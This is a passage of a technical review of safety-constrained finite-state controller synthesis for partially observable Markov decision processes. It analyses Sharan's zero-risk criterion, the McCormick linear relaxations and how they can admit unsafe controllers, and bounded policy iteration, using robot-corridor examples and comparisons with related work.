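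Similar constraints are used for fully observed systems. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) combines limits on the long-run distribution over states with a temporal-logic task, and uses integer linear programming to search for a deterministic policy.

The frequency constraint is stricter than Sharan's on runs that fail before earning anything. In the crude four-state corridor with an inescapable stairwell, it has the value 0.125 and forbids the risk of a fall, which her criterion allows. With two rows in the full corridor, no controller satisfies the frequency constraint, because a robot that tries to cross may fall and one that stays put remains in "waiting" forever. But the constraint allows a finite number of visits to "avoid" states even after the first reward, which Sharan wants to exclude.

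One can also express Sharan's aim exactly by adding a flag to each state of the closed-loop chain. The flag turns on at the first visit to a repeat state in a steady-state node, and avoid states are absorbing only while it is on. The long-run average of time spent in avoid states with the flag on, from the real start, is then the probability of a run that she wants to rule out. The flag is used only in the calculation, so the controller does not need to observe it, and it at most doubles the size of the chain.

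The constraint values for five controllers are as follows. The corridor controller uses a single steady-state node throughout.

| Controller | Success | Conservative | True-start | Frequency | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state model, α1 forever | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle between inner cells | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-state model, three nodes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crude corridor | 0.875 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
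| Five-state model, α1 forever | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

All four constraints rule out the last controller, which cycles through the avoid state forever. The conservative and true-start constraints each rule out controllers that the other allows, so neither is a looser version of the other. Only the flagged constraint allows every controller in the table with some chance of success.

### What strictness makes easier

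Sharan accepts the loss because the criterion suits an algorithm that improves the controller one node at a time. If safety depended on which pairs the controller reaches, changing one node could make another, unchanged node unsafe.

This can happen in the four-state model. The controller that issues α1 in both nodes satisfies the flagged constraint. If g1 instead issues α2 with probability 0.01, one run in a hundred goes to s3, earns a reward in g2 and then enters s4 under α1. The controller is now unsafe because of what it does in g2, although only g1 has changed. An algorithm using the flagged constraint would therefore have to check the whole controller after every change, including changes to transient nodes.

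Under the conservative criterion, behaviour in the transient nodes does not affect condition 1, so Sharan's algorithm applies the safety equations only when it improves a steady-state node. The algorithm starts at the node with the highest expected reward from the initial belief, and it can change this choice later without breaking the constraint.

Condition 1 also tests a new steady-state node immediately, before the controller has any way to enter it. A constraint that considered only reachable pairs would accept any behaviour at that node, and a problem would appear only once another node led to it. Condition 1 also does not depend on the system's starting distribution, so a controller that satisfies it keeps its guarantee if the robot starts somewhere else.

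### Losses from the choice of nodes

The division into transient and steady-state nodes restricts the controller further, because the designer assigns each node permanently to one group before the optimisation. This choice can affect the results substantially. In the five-state model, with one transient and one steady-state node, the passing controller from the previous section earned at most 4.36 and failed about one time in four.

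Suppose both nodes are steady-state nodes. In the first, the controller issues α1 and always moves to the second. In the second, it issues α2 and returns to the first with probability 0.35. Starting from s5, the system can leave for s4, but the next action is always α2, which brings it straight back. The controller therefore satisfies condition 1. From the real start, it eventually takes the system through s3 to s5 with probability 1, and its reward is 4.21.

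The controller that fails a quarter of the time scores higher on the objective, at 4.36 against 4.21. Sharan's procedure for finding a first controller would miss the better division anyway, because it assumes at least one node in each group. This loss is fairly easy to reduce, since only the number of nodes in each group matters. With six nodes, six divisions have at least one steady-state node, and a designer can try them all.

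Considering only one pair of avoid and repeat sets at a time can also lower the probability of success. Suppose a task allows the robot to settle in either of two rooms, and chance decides which room it enters. If the criterion uses only the pair for the first room, the controller earns no reward in the second, whether or not it settles there. It may then fail in half of all runs, even though a single controller could succeed in both rooms.

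The number of nodes is a more basic limit. According to *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023), a controller that remembers the last k observations needs up to (|Z| + 1)ᵏ nodes, where |Z| is the number of possible observations. The four-row corridor has 28 possible readings, so a controller needs up to 29 nodes to remember one reading, 841 for two and 24,389 for three. The same paper notes that such controllers can come arbitrarily close to the optimal policy as they grow. This holds for discounted reward but not for the probability of success, since every finite-state controller eventually fails in the dangerous gate example.

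*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) cites Sharan's work and that of Ahmadi and colleagues as examples of the finite-memory approach. It objects that performance depends heavily on the number of nodes, that finding the smallest sufficient number is undecidable, and that the optimisation reaches only local optima. These objections apply to finite-state controllers in general, and loosening condition 1 would not resolve them.

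### What later work kept

A 2020 paper by Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick kept the criterion almost unchanged. Ahmadi later used the same definition of a stochastic finite-state controller, including the symbols ω and κ, in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021).

A more substantial adaptation adds an adversary. *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) introduced the idea, and *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. A defender and an adversary both act on the system, and neither can observe its state exactly. The defender commits to a finite-state controller first, and the adversary responds with the controller that harms the defender most. The defender knows the size of the adversary's controller but not its probabilities.

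In this version, the defender maximises the probability of reaching a good recurrent class, whatever the adversary does. Runs that keep returning to an avoid state don't count towards that probability, so the objective doesn't need the separate zero constraint that Sharan's discounted reward requires. This version also has no transient and steady-state groups.

The search for a first controller still uses exact zeros. The algorithm starts with every choice allowed, then deletes any defender choice that, under some adversary action, could lead to an avoid state or out of the set of states where the defender hopes to remain. Like Sharan's heuristic for the same purpose, it considers only the latest observations, so it can miss controllers that exist.

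Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 20 cells, where an attack lowers the chance that a move goes as intended from 0.8 to 0.6. As a baseline they used a controller designed without an adversary, with a closed-loop chain built as in Sharan's thesis. The probabilities of success against an adversary with one node were:

| Defender's controller | 1 node | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 4 nodes |
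|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for attack, under attack | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Baseline, under attack | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Baseline, no attack | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Planning for the attack recovered about half of what the baseline lost to it. Extra memory helped much less. Going from one node to four raised the average by 0.04, but the standard deviation over 100 trials grew from 0.04 to 0.10, so a trial with four nodes could easily do worse than a trial with one.

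Some recent methods also exclude random choices. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) considers only deterministic controllers with a fixed number of nodes, for which the search problem is decidable and NP-complete. It first builds the memory into the model, then chooses one action for each observation in the enlarged model. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) also uses deterministic controllers, again without dividing the nodes into groups.

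Determinism makes the set of possible controllers finite, but it can lower the reward when the controller has few nodes. In the five-state model with two steady-state nodes, the best deterministic controller that passes condition 1 alternates strictly between α1 and α2. It earns 3.45, compared with 4.21 for the controller that chooses at random when to return to its first node.

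## From the constraint to a convex programme

The zero constraint in the conservative criterion is a limit over infinitely many steps, but an optimiser needs a finite set of equations. Sharan derives these from the Poisson equation, which links the long-run averages of a Markov chain to its transition probabilities. The resulting problem contains products of unknowns, which she replaces with linear inequalities so that a linear programming solver can handle it. This replacement loosens the constraint, so the resulting controller may be unsafe.

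### The Poisson equation

Let T be the transition matrix of the modified chain, in which avoid states are absorbing. Let r be the vector with 1 for every avoid state and 0 for every other state. The Poisson equation has two unknown vectors, u and h, with one entry per state of the chain:

(a) u = T u

(b) u + h − T h = r

(The sources write g for u, but here g stands for a node.)

The crude four-state corridor with an inescapable stairwell shows what the two parts do. Part (a) makes each entry of u the average of the entries one step later:

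u(Left) = 0.5 u(Left) + 0.5 u(Above)

u(Above) = 0.2 u(Left) + 0.1 u(Stairs) + 0.7 u(Goal)

The chain stays put in Stairs and Goal, so part (a) reduces to u = u there. Part (a) alone therefore has many solutions, including u = 0 everywhere and u = 1 everywhere. Part (b) determines u in these two states, because the two terms with h cancel and leave u(Stairs) = 1 and u(Goal) = 0. Part (a) then gives u(Left) = u(Above) = 0.125, the same long-run risk as before.

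Without h, part (b) would read u = r, and the risk in Left would have to be 0. The vector h accounts for the difference between the reward in the present step and the long-run average. Here one solution is h(Left) = −0.46875 and h(Above) = −0.21875, with zeros in Stairs and Goal. The absolute value of h(Left) is the expected number of steps before a fall, counting runs that never fall as zero. From Left, the chain spends an average of 3.75 steps in Left and Above, and the chance of a later fall is 0.125 at each of those steps, which gives 3.75 × 0.125 = 0.46875.

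Sharan cites a standard result that a finite chain always has a solution and that u is unique, while h is not. (Adding 1 to every entry of h changes nothing.) By the absorbing-state lemma, u is then the vector of long-run risks, one for each starting state. The zero constraint becomes

Σ ι_ss([s,g]) · u([s,g]) = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of a model state and a node, and u solves the Poisson equation for the modified chain.

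### The programme for one node

Sharan's algorithm changes one node at a time and leaves the others as they are. Let V([s,g]) be the expected discounted reward of the current controller from the pair [s,g]. To improve node g, the algorithm looks for new choices ω(g′,α|g,o) that raise this value by the same amount ε in every state. It maximises ε subject to

Improvement: V([s,g]) + ε ≤ r_rep(s) r_G(g) + β Σ O(o|s) ω(g′,α|g,o) T(s′|s,α) V([s′,g′]) for every s

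Poisson equation: u = T_ssd u and u + h − T_ssd h = r

Zero risk: Σ ι_ss([s,k]) u([s,k]) = 0

No return: ω(g′,α|g,o) = 0 for every transient node g′

Probabilities: Σ ω(g′,α|g,o) = 1 for every o, and ω ≥ 0

The Poisson, zero-risk and no-return conditions apply only when g is a steady-state node. For a transient node, the problem is an ordinary linear programme.

The sum in the zero-risk condition has to cover every steady-state node k, as it does above. Both works index the condition by the node under improvement, g, which suggests that it covers only pairs with g, but that would be too weak. Suppose another node k takes the system from a repeat state to some state m, and control then passes to g. If the new g takes the system from m to an avoid state, k becomes unsafe in that repeat state, even if g itself is safe in all repeat states.

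The improvement condition is linear, because V comes from the current controller and is a known number. The Poisson equation is not. Its row for the pair [s,g] reads

u([s,g]) = Σ O(o|s) ω(g′,α|g,o) T_mod(s′|s,α) u([s′,g′]),

and both ω and u are unknown. The same happens with h. Rows for other nodes contain only known probabilities. There is one product for each combination of next state, observation, next node and action, and each combination occurs once with u and once with h. The total is 2|S||O||G||Act|. The four-row corridor has 84 product states, 28 readings and five actions, so a controller with three nodes gives 70,560 products. If one first removes the combinations of cell and automaton state that never occur, 55 states and 46,200 products remain.

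Problems with such products are called bilinear and are generally non-convex. In a convex problem, any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted, which lets solvers find the best solution reliably. The zero constraint breaks this rule even in a small model where the sensor always gives the same reading and the controller has a single steady-state node.

| State | Next state under a | Next state under b |
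|---|---|---|
| Hall (repeat) | Room A | Room B |
| Room A | Hall | Pit |
| Room B | Pit | Hall |
| Pit (avoid) | Pit | Pit |

A controller that always issues action *a* moves between Hall and Room A forever, and one that always issues *b* moves between Hall and Room B. Both are safe. A controller that tosses a coin at each step has a one-half chance of picking the wrong action each time it visits a room, so it ends up in the pit with probability 1. The only safe probabilities of issuing *b* are 0 and 1.

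Controller design involves such products even without a safety constraint. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied "blind" controllers, which observe and remember nothing and draw every action from the same distribution. The expected cost contains products of action probabilities and state frequencies, and finding the best distribution is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from allowing random choice, since the best deterministic blind controller is easy to find by trying each action. In one of their constructions, the best probabilities depend on the square roots of the costs. Sharan keeps such products out of the reward by holding V fixed while she changes a node, but they remain in the safety constraint.

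### Replacing products with inequalities

Sharan uses the reformulation-linearization technique. It replaces each product xy with a new variable w and adds linear inequalities that the true product would satisfy. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x, y, 1 − x and 1 − y are all non-negative, and so are their products. Multiplying them out gives the four McCormick inequalities:

w ≥ 0, from xy ≥ 0

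w ≥ x + y − 1, from (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0

w ≤ x, from x(1 − y) ≥ 0

w ≤ y, from (1 − x)y ≥ 0

The region these inequalities describe is called the McCormick envelope. If x or y is 0 or 1, the inequalities force w to equal the true product. Otherwise they allow more than one value for w, and the spread is widest at x = y = ½. There the true product is ¼, but w can be anything from 0 to ½, so the error can be as large as ¼. For variables with other ranges, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges.

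With this replacement, the node-improvement problem becomes a linear programme. It is a relaxation, because every solution of the original problem also satisfies the linear programme when each w is set to the product it replaces. The improvement condition contains no replaced products, so a positive ε still guarantees a higher reward, but the zero constraint may no longer hold. Sharan's description of the outcome as "possibly sub-optimal" therefore understates the problem.

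### The bounds on h

The McCormick inequalities need a finite range for every variable. Probabilities and risks lie between 0 and 1, but h has no natural range, so Sharan sets −M₁ ≤ h ≤ M₂, with large constants M₁ and M₂ chosen by hand. She reports no harm to the solutions in her experiments and suggests that this may be because h appears in neither the objective nor the zero-risk condition, but adds that a rigorous analysis "remains to be carried out". Ahmadi and colleagues repeat the argument without mentioning that a rigorous analysis is missing.

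Bounds that are too narrow can reject safe controllers. Suppose that in some pair the system moves to an avoid state with probability 0.001 per step and otherwise stays where it is. The risk is 1, and by part (b), h in this pair must be 1,000 below its value in the avoid state. If M₁ and M₂ are 100 each, the equations have no solution, even if the controller never enters this pair, so the programme is no longer a relaxation.

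Wide bounds cause a more serious problem. Suppose a controller with one steady-state node chooses between two actions with probability ½ each. In an avoid state, where the system stays put, part (b) reads

u + h − (w₁ + w₂) = 1,

where w₁ and w₂ stand for the two products ½h. Their true sum is h, which gives u = 1, as it should. But if h can range from −M to M, the McCormick inequalities at h = 0 allow w₁ and w₂ any value between −M/2 and M/2. Setting both to −½ gives u = 0, which is possible as soon as M is at least 1. The relaxed programme can then assign zero risk to the avoid state itself. It can do the same for every other pair, so it accepts this controller in any model with a single reading, however dangerous it is. With M = 1,000, this works for any action probabilities between 0.0005 and 0.9995.

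Fortunately, the method can do without h. It is enough to fix u = 1 in the avoid states and require

u([s,g]) ≥ Σ O(o|s) ω(g′,α|g,o) T_mod(s′|s,α) u([s′,g′]), with u ≥ 0,

everywhere else. Any u that satisfies these conditions is at least as large as the true risk, so u = 0 in the tested pairs guarantees a risk of zero. In the crude corridor, for example, requiring u(Left) = 0 would force u(Above) to be 0, but u(Above) must be at least 0.1 × 1. The conditions therefore correctly reject this chain. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs*, use inequalities of this form to limit the probability of reaching a bad state. In Sharan's problem, they would halve the number of products and remove the hand-picked bounds.

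### Unsafe controllers that pass

The products of ω and u remain, and relaxing them also allows unsafe controllers. In a tested pair, u must be 0, so each w that contributes to it must be 0. The inequality w ≥ ω + u − 1 permits this whenever ω + u ≤ 1. If a choice leads to a successor with risk 0.2, the relaxed constraint allows that choice with probability up to 0.8, which gives a true risk of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

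| Risk of the successor | Highest probability allowed | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only successors with u = 1 are excluded completely. In general these are just the avoid states, where u is fixed at 1, because the relaxation can understate the risk of any other pair.

The errors can add up. Ten choices with probability 0.1 each, all leading to successors with risk 0.9, also pass the relaxed constraint, although their true risk is 0.9. Repetition can make the error even larger. Suppose the successor with risk 0.2 is a bridge where the robot falls into an avoid state with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to the repeat state where it started. The relaxed equations hold with u = 0 in the repeat state and u = 0.2 on the bridge. But a controller that chooses the bridge with probability 0.8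 crosses it repeatedly, so the robot eventually falls with probability 1.

A tighter convex relaxation would not close this gap entirely. In the two-room model, always issuing a and always issuing b are both safe, so every relaxation must allow both. A convex relaxation must also allow the coin toss between them, which has a risk of 1. This applies to the semidefinite relaxations that Sharan mentions as the main alternative to hers.

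The gap does no harm in some tasks. In the corridor task "reach cell 6 and stay there", every state is either the repeat state or an avoid state, so a tested pair can lead only to successors with risk 0 or 1. The McCormick inequalities are exact for these if u is fixed at 1 in the avoid states. The gap is more likely to do harm in Sharan's patrol task, in which the robot repeatedly visits cells 0 and 6. The only avoid states there are those in which the robot has already entered the stairwell, so many pairs can have a risk between 0 and 1.

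### Checking the result

One can hold the new controller fixed and test whether it is safe, but the published algorithm does not do this. When the programme finds a positive ε, the loop replaces the choices in the node, recomputes V but not u, and moves on. This is true of the algorithm in both Sharan's thesis and the 2020 paper.

Both works solve the Poisson equation again when they add a steady-state node, and they discard candidates that would violate the zero constraint. But if an earlier update has made the controller unsafe, every candidate fails this test, so the algorithm adds no more steady-state nodes and eventually returns the unsafe controller. The description of this step mentions a Poisson solution from the latest evaluation, so Sharan's software may have computed more than the printed loop shows. The published plots show the number of nodes, the reward, the chance of reaching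 the goal within 20 steps and the frequency of visits to repeat states, but not the risk.

The missing test takes little computation, because a requirement of exactly zero depends only on which transitions have positive probability. One starts from all pairs of a repeat state and a steady-state node, follows these transitions, and checks whether they ever lead to an avoid state. If they do, one rejects the update and keeps the old node. (Solvers return tiny non-zero numbers through rounding, so one should first set these to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities.) Rejection keeps the controller safe, but the search may get stuck, because the programme will produce the same unsafe update the next time the search reaches that node.

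Branch and bound can find safe updates rather than only reject unsafe ones. It splits the range of a variable into parts and solves a tighter relaxation for each. Suppose the risk of a successor is split at 0.1. In the upper part, the inequalities include w ≥ 0.1ω, so w = 0 forces ω = 0 and rules out the successor with risk 0.2. In the lower part, the true risk that the relaxation can miss is at most 0.025, down from 0.25. Further splits reduce this risk, but never to exactly zero. A product is zero only if the controller never makes the choice (ω = 0) or the successor is safe (u = 0), so the search has to branch on these two cases to eliminate the risk. Sharan cites branch-and-bound solvers that use McCormick inequalities this way, but her algorithm stops after the first relaxation.

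### A linear programme that stays safe

A different linear programme avoids the problem by tightening the constraint. For a controller that satisfies the zero constraint, let Z be the set of all zero-risk pairs of a state and a steady-state node. Z contains every tested pair and none with an avoid state. It is also closed, meaning no transition leads out of it, because a zero-risk pair cannot lead to one with positive risk.

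To improve a steady-state node g, go through the states s for which [s,g] is in Z. For each such state, set

ω(g′,α|g,o) = 0

whenever the sensor can give the reading o in s and the action α can lead to a state s′ such that [s′,g′] is outside Z. Then solve the programme with only the improvement, no-return and probability conditions. The rows for other nodes have not changed, and the new choices in g cannot lead out of Z, so Z is still closed. All tested pairs therefore keep a risk of zero. The programme contains no products, and it needs neither u nor h. It always has a solution, since the current choices satisfy it with ε = 0.

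This is a restriction, so it can miss better controllers. In the model with two rooms, the controller that always issues *a* has zero risk in Hall and Room A, but not in Room B. The restriction forbids *b* in Hall because *b* leads to Room B, which rules out ever switching to the other safe controller. In the bridge example, the restriction forbids the bridge altogether, whereas the relaxation allowed it with probability 0.8.

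One can also use a smaller closed set, as long as it contains all tested pairs. A smaller set offers fewer permitted destinations, but it also restricts the node in fewer states, so neither choice is always better. For the task of reaching cell 6 and staying there, Z consists of the tested pairs alone, and the restriction loses nothing. (Methods based on belief supports, which a later section covers, instead work out which choices are safe before optimising the reward.)

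### Searching over 0/1 choices

The McCormick inequalities are exact when one of the two factors is 0 or 1. *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information* (2020) and *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) consider problems with a fixed number of steps, in which the controller chooses each action based on the current observation and the time step. Such problems always have an optimal deterministic controller, so one can require each action probability to be 0 or 1, which makes the inequalities exact. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard solvers can handle directly, although solving it can take exponential time in the worst case.

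Controllers that run forever with a fixed set of nodes can need random choices, as the five-state model showed. But the zero constraint depends only on the controller support, so it is enough to make the support a 0/1 matter and leave the probabilities free. Let z(g′,α,o) be 1 if node g may make the choice and 0 if not, and let c([s,k]) be 0 if the pair belongs to a closed safe set and 1 if not. The conditions are

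ω(g′,α|g,o) ≤ z(g′,α,o)

c = 0 in tested pairs and c = 1 in avoid states

c([s′,g′]) ≤ c([s,g]) + 1 − z(g′,α,o) if this choice can lead from [s,g] to [s′,g′]

c([s′,k′]) ≤ c([s,k]) if another steady-state node k can lead from [s,k] to [s′,k′]

These conditions describe the zero-probability constraint exactly, and they allow a search over all closed sets instead of fixing the current one. In the two-room model, they permit the policies "always a" and "always b" but rule out every mixture of the two. For the four-row corridor with three steady-state nodes and 55 product states, the programme for one node has 420 variables z and 165 variables c, compared with 46,200 products in Sharan's formulation.

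Other recent work drops the linear programme. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* combines a logic solver that generates candidate deterministic controllers with a model checker that computes their probabilities.

### Convex approximations from the safe side

Another group of methods works with products of continuous variables but overestimates the risk instead of underestimating it. Most come from research on Markov models with adjustable parameters. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* that designing a randomised finite-state controller is equivalent to choosing the parameters of such a Markov chain, where each probability ω is a parameter.

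The convex-concave procedure, which Cubuktepe and colleagues apply to this problem, rewrites each product as

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²).

The first term is convex. The procedure replaces the second with its tangent at the current solution (x̂, ŷ), which gives a convex expression that is never too small:

xy + ½(x − x̂)² + ½(y − ŷ)².

The procedure solves the convex problem, moves the tangent point to the new solution and repeats. If the overestimated risk meets the limit, so does the true risk. *Synthesis in pMDPs* (2018) states this guarantee correctly. One proposition in the 2021 paper reverses it, although the paper's main theorem relies on the correct direction.

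At first there may be no solution that meets all the convex constraints. The method therefore adds penalty variables that measure the violations and tries to bring them to zero. If it gets stuck while any penalty is still positive, it has to restart from a different point. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020) uses the same approach for POMDPs whose transition probabilities are not known exactly. The starting point can also affect the quality of the result, so *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* (2019) ran the procedure from ten random starting points for each setting and kept the best result.

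This procedure is poorly suited to a limit of exactly zero. Suppose a choice leads from a tested pair to a safe successor, and its probability changes by 0.1. The true risk stays at zero, but the convex expression adds ½ · 0.1² = 0.005 to the estimate, which exceeds the limit. The controller therefore cannot change such a choice at all. With a risk budget of 0.01, a single choice of this kind could change by up to about 0.14 per round. Identifying the zero-risk pairs beforehand and setting their u to 0 removes the obstacle, because their products then vanish. With a limit of zero, this leads back to the linear restriction.

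Cubuktepe and colleagues identify states with zero risk beforehand by analysing the graph of possible transitions. To keep that analysis valid, they require every transition possible in the model to have at least a small positive probability. The controller's support and whether the risk is zero are then both fixed before the optimisation starts. Their method can adjust a controller's quality, in Sharan's sense, but it can't find the structure that makes the controller safe.

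The same paper also develops a faster method that replaces each product with a linear approximation around the current solution. This approximation can be too high or too low, so the method limits the size of each step. After each step, a model checker computes the true probability for the new parameters. If the probability has improved, the method accepts the step and allows a larger one next time. Otherwise it rejects the step and tries a smaller one. Sharan's algorithm has no such check. Cubuktepe and colleagues found that a check takes much less computation than an optimisation step and makes the search faster, since each round starts from correct probabilities. They solved problems with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters, whereas exact formulations were limited to a few of each.

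Ahmadi and colleagues dismissed earlier work of this kind because it could not handle temporal-logic tasks and required assumptions about the controller's structure. The first objection is weak because such tasks reduce to reaching certain sets of states, as Cubuktepe and colleagues point out. For a finite-state controller with a fixed support, these sets are the good recurrent classes. The second objection is more serious for the zero constraint because the designer needs to find that structure.

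### Recent work on related control problems

Engineers who design controllers for continuous systems face similar products, usually between unknown matrices. *Consensus-Based Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis* (2026) replaces a constraint containing such a product with a stricter semidefinite one, which is convex. For single numbers, the replacement uses the inequality xy ≤ ¼(x + y)², whose right side is again a convex upper bound on the product. The method starts from a controller that meets the constraint and improves it step by step. Each new problem has a solution because leaving the controller unchanged is always allowed. However, the original constraint is a strict inequality, so a valid controller has some margin, whereas a constraint of exactly zero risk leaves none.

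Stricter constraints can exclude a great deal. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) discusses systems whose equations multiply the state by the control input. A common approach treats the state in this product as an unknown disturbance and requires the controller to handle every possible value. Most of the resulting trajectories can never occur, so the requirement is stricter than necessary, like Sharan's test of pairs that the controller never reaches. The alternative, searching for a polynomial function that proves stability along the true trajectories, is still a single convex programme and can guarantee stability from a larger set of starting points.

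One can also build a finite-state controller without optimising its transition probabilities. In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) simulate the system, collect the beliefs that occur just before each observation, and select a limited number of them as nodes. At each step, the controller updates its current belief with the new observation, chooses an action, predicts the next belief and replaces that prediction with one of the selected beliefs. On 11 benchmark problems, this method earned more reward than other ways of compressing the history into the same amount of memory.

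The method maximises discounted reward and has no zero-probability constraint. If one were added, replacing a belief with a stored one could lose information that matters for safety. If the true belief gives cell 9 a probability of 0.001 and the stored belief gives it zero, a move to the right can look safe even though the robot may slip into the stairwell. A safe version would have to choose a stored belief whose support includes every state the robot might be in.

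## Improving and enlarging the controller step by step

The programme for one node does not determine which node to improve next or when the controller needs more memory. Sharan makes both decisions using bounded policy iteration, which Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier developed for POMDPs without a safety constraint.

### Evaluating, improving and adding nodes

The method first evaluates the current controller by solving one linear equation for each pair of state and node:

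V([s,g]) = r(s) r_G(g) + β Σ Pr([s′,g′] | [s,g]) V([s′,g′]).

In the four-row corridor, 55 product states and three nodes give 165 equations. One can also solve them by starting with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which multiplies the largest possible error by β each time.

If the state is uncertain, the value of node g at belief b is the average Σ b(s) V([s,g]). With two states, each node's value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of the states. The controller's value at a belief is the height of the highest line there, because the controller can start in the best node for that belief.

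The improvement programme raises one node's value line by the same amount ε at every state, so the new line is parallel to the old one. Nodes that lead to the improved node also gain value, and no node loses value at any state.

Each improvement condition in the linear programme has a dual variable, a weight that measures how strongly the condition limits ε. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a belief. When the best ε is zero, this is a "tangent belief", at which no choice of action and next node earns more than the node already does. Poupart and Boutilier showed that the method has reached a local optimum exactly when every node has such a belief.

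The method then computes the beliefs that can follow each tangent belief after one reading and one action. If taking some action and then moving to an existing node would give a higher value at one of these beliefs than the current controller does, the method adds a new node that does this. At first no other node leads to the new one, but later improvements can create such links.

For example, suppose a controller cannot see a light but earns a reward of 1 for each step in which it is on, with β = 0.9. Keep leaves the light as it is and Flip changes it. A single node that always issues Keep has the value 10 if the light is on and 0 if it is off. Issuing Flip with probability p would lower the value for the "on" state by 9p, so ε is zero and the tangent belief is "certainly on". After one Flip from that belief, the light is certainly off. From there, another Flip followed by the existing node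 earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 0. The method adds a node that does this, so the controller now has a good starting node for either state.

Now suppose the single node tosses a fair coin between Keep and Flip. Its values are 5.5 for on and 4.5 for off. Any change in the probabilities raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount, so ε is again zero. The tangent belief gives each state probability ½ and stays the same after either action. The coin toss is optimal at that belief, so the method finds nothing to add. Because it doesn't check for improvements at the starting belief, it stops at 5.5 even if the light is known to be on at the start, when Keep alone would earn 10.

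Sharan considers it an advantage that policy iteration can start from uniform probabilities, where her gradient method may get stuck because the gradient is zero. But policy iteration can get stuck too, as the example of the light shows.

### States that block every improvement

The requirement to raise the value in every state causes a more serious problem in the corridor. Once the robot has entered the stairwell, the automaton stays in "failed" and the robot earns nothing, whatever the controller does. The value in these states is 0 before and after any change, so the improvement condition becomes 0 + ε ≤ 0, and no node can have a positive ε.

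The dual variables do not help either. All their weight can fall on a failed state, which leads only to failed states, so adding a node would bring no improvement. As printed in both Sharan's thesis and the paper by Ahmadi and colleagues, the algorithm would return the corridor controller it started with. The published values rise from one iteration to the next, so the software must have treated failed states differently from the printed programme.

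A simple repair is to give each state its own gain ε(s) ≥ 0 and maximise a weighted sum of the gains. A gain in one state is then enough, as long as no state loses value. If all gains are zero, the dual variables still form a tangent belief after rescaling. The repair also helps with states that already have the highest possible value, such as cell 6 when a safe steady-state node is in control.

### What changes under the zero constraint

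The constrained algorithm needs an initial controller that meets the zero-probability constraint. It also needs a maximum number of nodes and a limit on how many to add at a time. The algorithm imposes the safety conditions when it improves a steady-state node, and it also restricts which nodes it may add.

A new node joins the group of the node whose tangent belief led to it. If that is the steady-state group, the new node may move only to steady-state nodes. The algorithm then tests each combination of an action α and a next node g. It temporarily adds a steady-state node that issues α and moves to g after every reading, solves the Poisson equation for the enlarged controller, and rejects the combination if the long-run risk from any tested pair is positive.

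A much shorter calculation gives the same answer. Nothing leads to the temporary node yet, so it cannot change the risk of any existing pair. If the existing controller is safe, it is enough to check that α takes the system from every repeat state only to states where g has zero risk. Evaluating the existing controller already gives these risks. The printed procedure instead solves a new system of equations for every combination, and repeats this for every belief one step ahead, although the result does not depend on the belief. In the four-row corridor, there can be 140 such beliefs for a single tangent belief.

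The test is also stricter than it needs to be, because the temporary node's action cannot depend on its reading. Suppose again that Stop is the only action certain to keep the robot in cell 6. If the task is to reach cell 6 and stay there, only a node that always issues Stop can pass the test. Such a node earns the same as its successor in cell 6 and delays it by a step everywhere else, so it never raises the value. Once the existing steady-state nodes are safe, the algorithm can therefore add only transient nodes in this task. Letting the action depend on the reading would remove this limit, and the controller format already allows it.

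The patrol task, in which the robot repeatedly visits cells 0 and 6, is easier in this respect. The robot completes a round at one end of the corridor, far from the stairwell, so many actions can pass the test.

### Finding a first controller

Sharan describes two ways to find a controller that meets the zero constraint. The first is another bilinear programme, which uses one Poisson equation to keep the risk at zero and a second to compute the long-run share of time the system spends in repeat states while the controller is in a steady-state node. If this share is positive, the system has some chance of settling into a good recurrent class, so the solver can stop at the first solution with a positive share. If there is no such solution, one adds steady-state nodes and tries again.

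This programme must find all nodes at once. With 55 product states, 28 readings, five actions and three nodes, it contains 277,200 products of unknowns, six times as many as the programme for one node. Relaxing these products would again allow unsafe controllers, so the result would need a separate safety check.

The second way is the heuristic that considers only the latest reading. It starts with a controller that allows every choice and builds the graph of possible transitions. It then deletes every choice that could lead to a forbidden state from some state compatible with the reading. Finally, it rebuilds the graph and checks that the system can still keep returning to a repeat state forever.

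Sharan tested the heuristic on the patrol task, in a variant of the corridor where up and down moves never slip:

| Rows | No slips, position known | Slips, position known | Slips, noisy readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none exists | none exists | none exists |
| 2 | found | none exists | none exists |
| 3 | found | found | exists, but missed |
| 4 or more | found | found | found |

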